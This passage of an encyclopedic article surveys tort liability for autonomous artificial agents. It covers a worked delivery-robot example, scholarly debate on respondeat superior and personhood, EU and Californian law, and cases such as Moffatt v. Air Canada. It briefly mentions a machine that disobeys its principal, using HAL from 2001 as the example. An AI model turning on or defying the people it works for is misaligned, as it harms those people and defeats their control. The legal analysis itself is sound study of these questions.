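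Under these comparisons, the loss usually falls first on whoever keeps, supervises or employs the agent. That is normally the operator, which includes a private user whose own robot runs an errand. Developers and other suppliers pay if their product was defective, if they were careless, or if they kept enough control to count as the employer. The comparisons don't set fixed percentages for operators, users and developers.

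### An illustration: the robot that left its route

This example does not come from the book. A shop's delivery robot leaves its mapped route, cuts through a car park and knocks down a pedestrian, who has done nothing wrong. The injuries cost $100,000. No robot of this model has left its route before, and the shop has maintained it properly.

| Claim | Who would pay | What the pedestrian must prove | Likely result |
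|---|---|---|---|
| Operator negligence | The shop | The shop was careless and this caused the injury | $0 |
| Product liability | The supplier | A defect caused the injury | $100,000 if there was a reasonable safer design |
| Domestic animal rule | The shop | The shop knew, or had reason to know, of an unusual dangerous tendency | $0 |
| Wild animal rule | The shop | The robot belongs to a dangerous class and the injury came from a typical danger | Probably $0, because a small robot is not dangerous enough |
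| *Respondeat superior* | The shop | The robot drove carelessly by human standards, resembled an employee and was still doing its job | $100,000 if the court accepts all three |

For the product claim, the pedestrian might argue that the robot should have had a software boundary to stop it at the edge of its route. If adding one would have cost much less than the injuries it would have prevented, the pedestrian has a strong case for a design defect.

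Now suppose two customers had warned the shop a week earlier that this robot was wandering off its route and driving at people. If the shop ignored them, it is probably liable in negligence. If it withdrew the robot and put it back to work only after an engineer had inspected it and found no fault, the negligence claim may fail. Under the domestic animal rule, the shop would still owe $100,000, because it knew of the tendency and its precautions do not matter.

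The pedestrian cannot collect the $100,000 twice. If a court found both firms at fault and assigned 30% of the responsibility to the shop and 70% to the supplier, the shop would owe $30,000 and the supplier $70,000. In some places the pedestrian could demand the whole sum from either firm and leave that firm to recover the other firm's share.

If the shop pays the full $100,000 under *respondeat superior*, it will want to recover the money. An employer can in principle recover from a careless employee, as an English company did from its lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but the robot has no assets. The shop would have to claim against the supplier instead. If it could not prove a defect, or its contract with the supplier ruled out such claims, it would bear the whole loss.

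## Responses from scholars and lawmakers, 2012 to 2026

In February 2012 the law professor Frank Pasquale organised an online symposium on the book on the legal blog Concurring Opinions. Chopra answered most of the posts and then summarised the exchange on his own blog, so the summaries reflect his view of it.

Much of the symposium's discussion was about personhood. Sonia Katyal asked whether anyone had yet made a case for artificial agents as strong as the historical case for corporations. Ugo Pagallo accepted the book's analysis of agency but questioned its argument for personhood. Partway through, Chopra remarked that no one had yet responded to the chapters on contracts and knowledge. He mentions no discussion of the tort chapter in his summaries, so the symposium's objections affect it only through ideas it shares with the rest of the book.

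Deborah DeMott's opinion carried weight because she had been the reporter, or lead drafter, of the 2006 restatement of agency law, whose commentary states that a program cannot be an agent. According to Chopra, DeMott called the book's attempt "lively and ingenious" but doubted that agency law fitted artificial agents exactly. Chopra replied by defending the reasons for thinking agency law would work. An inexact fit is a bigger problem in tort than in contract, because *respondeat superior* requires an employee and a wrong as well as an agent.

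Ryan Calo questioned the intentional stance. Chopra took him to be accusing the book of primitive anthropomorphism, and thought this a thorough misreading. Calo also said he did not know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer. Chopra asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars. His reply shows that robots can do things hammers cannot, but not that accident law should treat them differently. If a NASA rover damaged someone's car during a test, the owner would still sue NASA.

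Ian Kerr, whose views on autonomy Chopra and White had criticised in 2004, thought the book relied too heavily on old legal categories when artificial agents might need new ones. But he also thought the slow development of the common law was the best way to deal with these agents. Chopra agreed, and described the book as a first attempt to start that process.

James Grimmelmann's post, *Complex Systems and Law*, discusses the symposium's clearest tort case, *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison*. In that 1977 New York case, an electricity company negligently cut off a customer's power, tried to blame its computer, and lost. Grimmelmann compares the company's argument to saying that Bob the lineman had cut the power, not the company. The comparison works whether the computer is a tool or something like an employee, which may be why courts could go so long without choosing between the two.

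Patrick S. O'Donnell, a commenter who had not yet read the book, made a more basic objection in *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"* (2012). O'Donnell argued that concepts such as intentionality and moral agency belong to humans and, to a limited extent, other animals, and that nobody should apply them to machines, even as metaphors. Chopra replied that he did not believe only carbon-based things could have human intentionality and morality. This dispute usually does not affect negligence cases, which do not depend on intent.

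### The dispute over vicarious liability

Later scholars took up the question of tort liability, which the symposium had mostly passed over. Lior repeatedly cites Chopra and White's tort chapter and agrees that the choice of comparison for artificial agents matters, but rejects two of the comparisons they considered.

Lior objects to comparing artificial agents to animals because nobody can reliably sort the agents into wild and domestic ones when their reasoning is hidden. Lior also objects that animals have needs of their own, whereas people build artificial agents to serve human purposes. In Lior's view, the sorting hardly matters anyway, because both animal rules will usually lead to strict liability. That is doubtful, because the domestic rule may leave the first victim of an apparently safe robot without compensation.

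Lior sees a similar weakness in the comparison to a child, which also misleadingly suggests that the machine will grow up to be a responsible adult. The comparison also leaves unclear who the parent is, because a robot may have an owner, an operator, a designer, a trainer and a programmer, all with some control over what it does.

Lior prefers *respondeat superior* and calls artificial agents "judgment-proof", meaning they have nothing with which to pay damages, so someone behind the machine must pay instead. Lior would choose whoever had control over it, and would allow the victim to claim the full amount from any one of several principals. In one of the article's examples, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping centre's car park. The centre would be the principal if it owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it. If the designer knew about the fault and failed to update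 the software, the designer would share the liability.

Lior's argument is partly economic. Negligence encourages people to take care but does little to limit how often they do something risky. Suppose each extra robot delivery earns a shop $1 and causes, on average, $1.50 of injuries even when the shop takes every reasonable precaution. The shop makes the delivery under negligence because it pays for none of those injuries. Strict liability would make it pay, so it would lose an average of 50 cents per delivery and have a reason to send the robot out less.

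Some scholars want to confine this kind of liability to dangerous uses. Lior cites Yavar Bathaee, who would apply *respondeat superior* to autonomous systems only in critical settings or where a failure would probably hurt outsiders. Lior replies that nobody can draw that line clearly, and that there is a risk of discouraging useful inventions on both sides of it.

Lior's version departs from ordinary vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by the employee. Since a machine cannot be liable, Lior concedes that its principal is technically held primarily liable. The victim apparently does not have to show that the machine behaved badly by human standards. This avoids the hardest step in applying the rule to a robot, but makes the principal's liability much less like an employer's.

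Huberman's theory still requires the machine's conduct to fall below the standard of a reasonable person before its "deployer", who may be its user or distributor, has to pay. Huberman argues that liability for every injury a machine causes would be a form of absolute liability foreign to tort law. If a child runs out from behind a van and a shop's delivery robot, travelling at a sensible speed, cannot stop in time, the shop would probably owe nothing under Huberman's theory but would have to pay under Lior's.

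Huberman explains the theory with three crane accidents borrowed from the law professor Ryan Abbott:

- A human operator misjudges where to lower a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. The passer-by claims in negligence.
- The operator works properly, but the crane is defective and tips over. The passer-by claims in product liability.
- A computer operates the crane and misjudges where to lower the frame.

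Current law groups the third accident with the second, because the computer is part of a product. Abbott groups it with the first, because the computer has replaced the worker and made the same mistake. Huberman agrees, and adds that it would be unfair for a firm to escape liability by handing the job to a machine, since the firm can be liable if it lowers the frame badly itself.

Huberman's theory supports two of Chopra and White's ideas and applies them to accidents. Huberman credits them with the category of a legal agent that is not a legal person (page 25 of their book) and cites their defence of the intentional stance, but uses the stance only to judge outward behaviour. Under this theory, a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign, whatever happened inside its software. The pedestrian would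 not need expensive experts to explain the code.

Huberman also considers agency law's requirements of consent and loyalty redundant for a machine deployed only for its deployer's purposes. The law imposes them because a human agent has interests that may conflict with the principal's, and such a machine has no interests of that kind. The category of agent without personhood also addresses Calo's suggestion, made after the symposium, that the law may need something "halfway between person and object".

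The human standard may produce odd results as machines improve. A car that causes far fewer accidents than human drivers might still make a mistake no human would make, and its deployer would have to pay. If a robot fails to detect a person in complete darkness, its deployer might escape liability because a human would have seen nothing, even though the robot's sensors should have detected the person. Product liability handles the second case better, since a court can compare the robot with a safer robot.

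Scholars also disagree about machines that disobey. Vladeck uses the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. An agent who defies the principal's instructions and goes off on a frolic is no longer an agent in the conventional sense, so agency law might fail in the cases where victims most need it. Lior avoids this problem by denying that a machine can go on a frolic. Huberman asks whether the harm came from a risk characteristic of deploying the machine. This approach draws on *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a care organisation liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children. The abuse was contrary to the organisation's wishes, but the job had materially increased the risk of it. On Huberman's approach, disobedience alone would not end the deployer's liability.

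### The case for keeping the tool view

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, reject the effort to make programs legal agents. They cite Chopra and White's book and their 2009 article on contracts, and dispute the claim that a program can be an agent without having full legal capacity. The usual precedent for that claim is a child, who can make a contract for a parent even when the child couldn't make the same contract personally. Seng and Tan point out that even a child must understand enough to consent to the role and carry it out. They also reject the comparison with companies and ships, because people make a company's decisions and direct a ship's voyages.

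They describe current systems as "Weak AI", without true autonomy or desires, and would reconsider only if someone demonstrated "Strong AI", which they equate with human intelligence. That description fits the narrow systems of 2021 better than general-purpose models. Their main argument, which does not depend on it, is that the law can resolve problems in contract and tort by treating artificial agents as "instruments or extensions" of the people who use them.

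Before the symposium began, Chopra had addressed the similar question of why not to hold designers or deployers responsible for everything their agents do. His answer drew on contracts and on privacy, where treating a program as a legal agent defeats the argument that nobody's privacy suffers if only a machine reads their email. Neither example shows that accident law needs to treat programs as legal agents.

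In an accident case, the word "instrument" could mean two things. If the robot is a tool like a ladder, the shop is liable only for using it carelessly. If the robot is an extension of the shop, its bad driving counts as the shop's, and the pedestrian wins whenever a human driver would have been at fault. The second reading gives nearly the same result as Huberman's theory without calling the robot an agent, so if a court adopts it, the practical disagreement is smaller than the disagreement over labels.

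Gervais and Nay take a position close to the book's preference for agency without personhood. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct, and attribute that conduct to identifiable human principals through existing doctrines, including *respondeat superior*. They argue that this serves the practical purposes of personhood without its moral implications. Their approach weakens the case for holding the agent itself liable, the chapter's most speculative option, because it gives the victim a solvent defendant without creating a new legal person.

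They also propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and cite in support experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. The proposal extends the intentional stance to torts that require intent, which a negligence standard cannot cover. Herbosch, by contrast, favours targeted refinements of tort law, such as a wider definition of manufacturing defects.

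### Is software a product?

One reader of the 2012 symposium thought legislatures should act before judges did. *The Next Time He Runs for President, Mitt Romney Will Say Robots...* (2012) predicted that courts would issue piecemeal, conflicting decisions that legislators would then have to fix.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as persons. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter that, according to Lior, described the idea as closer to science fiction than to real experience. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its approach, stating that AI systems have no legal personality and recommending strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems.

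The Commission did not adopt that recommendation. In 2022 it proposed a milder directive that would have helped claimants prove that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Operators' liability in the EU therefore still depends mainly on national law.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a larger change for suppliers by expressly including software in its definition of a product, however it is delivered. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The hospital program that recommends drug doses over the internet, which looked much like a service in 2011, will count as a product. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity will not count, and neither will information alone, so a European reader poisoned by bad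 advice in an e-book about mushrooms would still need another kind of claim.

The directive also addresses some problems of proof. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects those updates introduce.

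Manufacturers are still partly protected from liability for a product's unpredictable behaviour. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it does not help an investor ruined by a bank's faulty trading program.

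American courts are still deciding the question case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The court in the mushroom case had made a similar distinction in 1991. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the point.

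### Can a defendant blame the machine?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline made a new version of the electricity company's excuse from 1977. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, and Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that allows recovery of some purely financial losses. The decision fits the tool view, and the tribunal did not need a theory of agency to reach it.

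California has enacted a similar rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

It does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. If a delivery robot leaves its route for the first time and knocks someone down, a Californian shop cannot argue in its defense that the robot made its own decision. It can still argue that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect the detour, so a pedestrian who sues for negligence could still lose. The pedestrian would win under Lior's theory, and also under Huberman's if the robot had driven badly.

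When both a human and a machine contributed to an accident, a jury may divide the responsibility. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Such a verdict is slow and expensive to obtain because it requires evidence about both the driver's conduct and the product's design.

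Great Britain adopted a simpler rule for cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that it drove worse than a person would have. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves, so it would not help a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot on the pavement.
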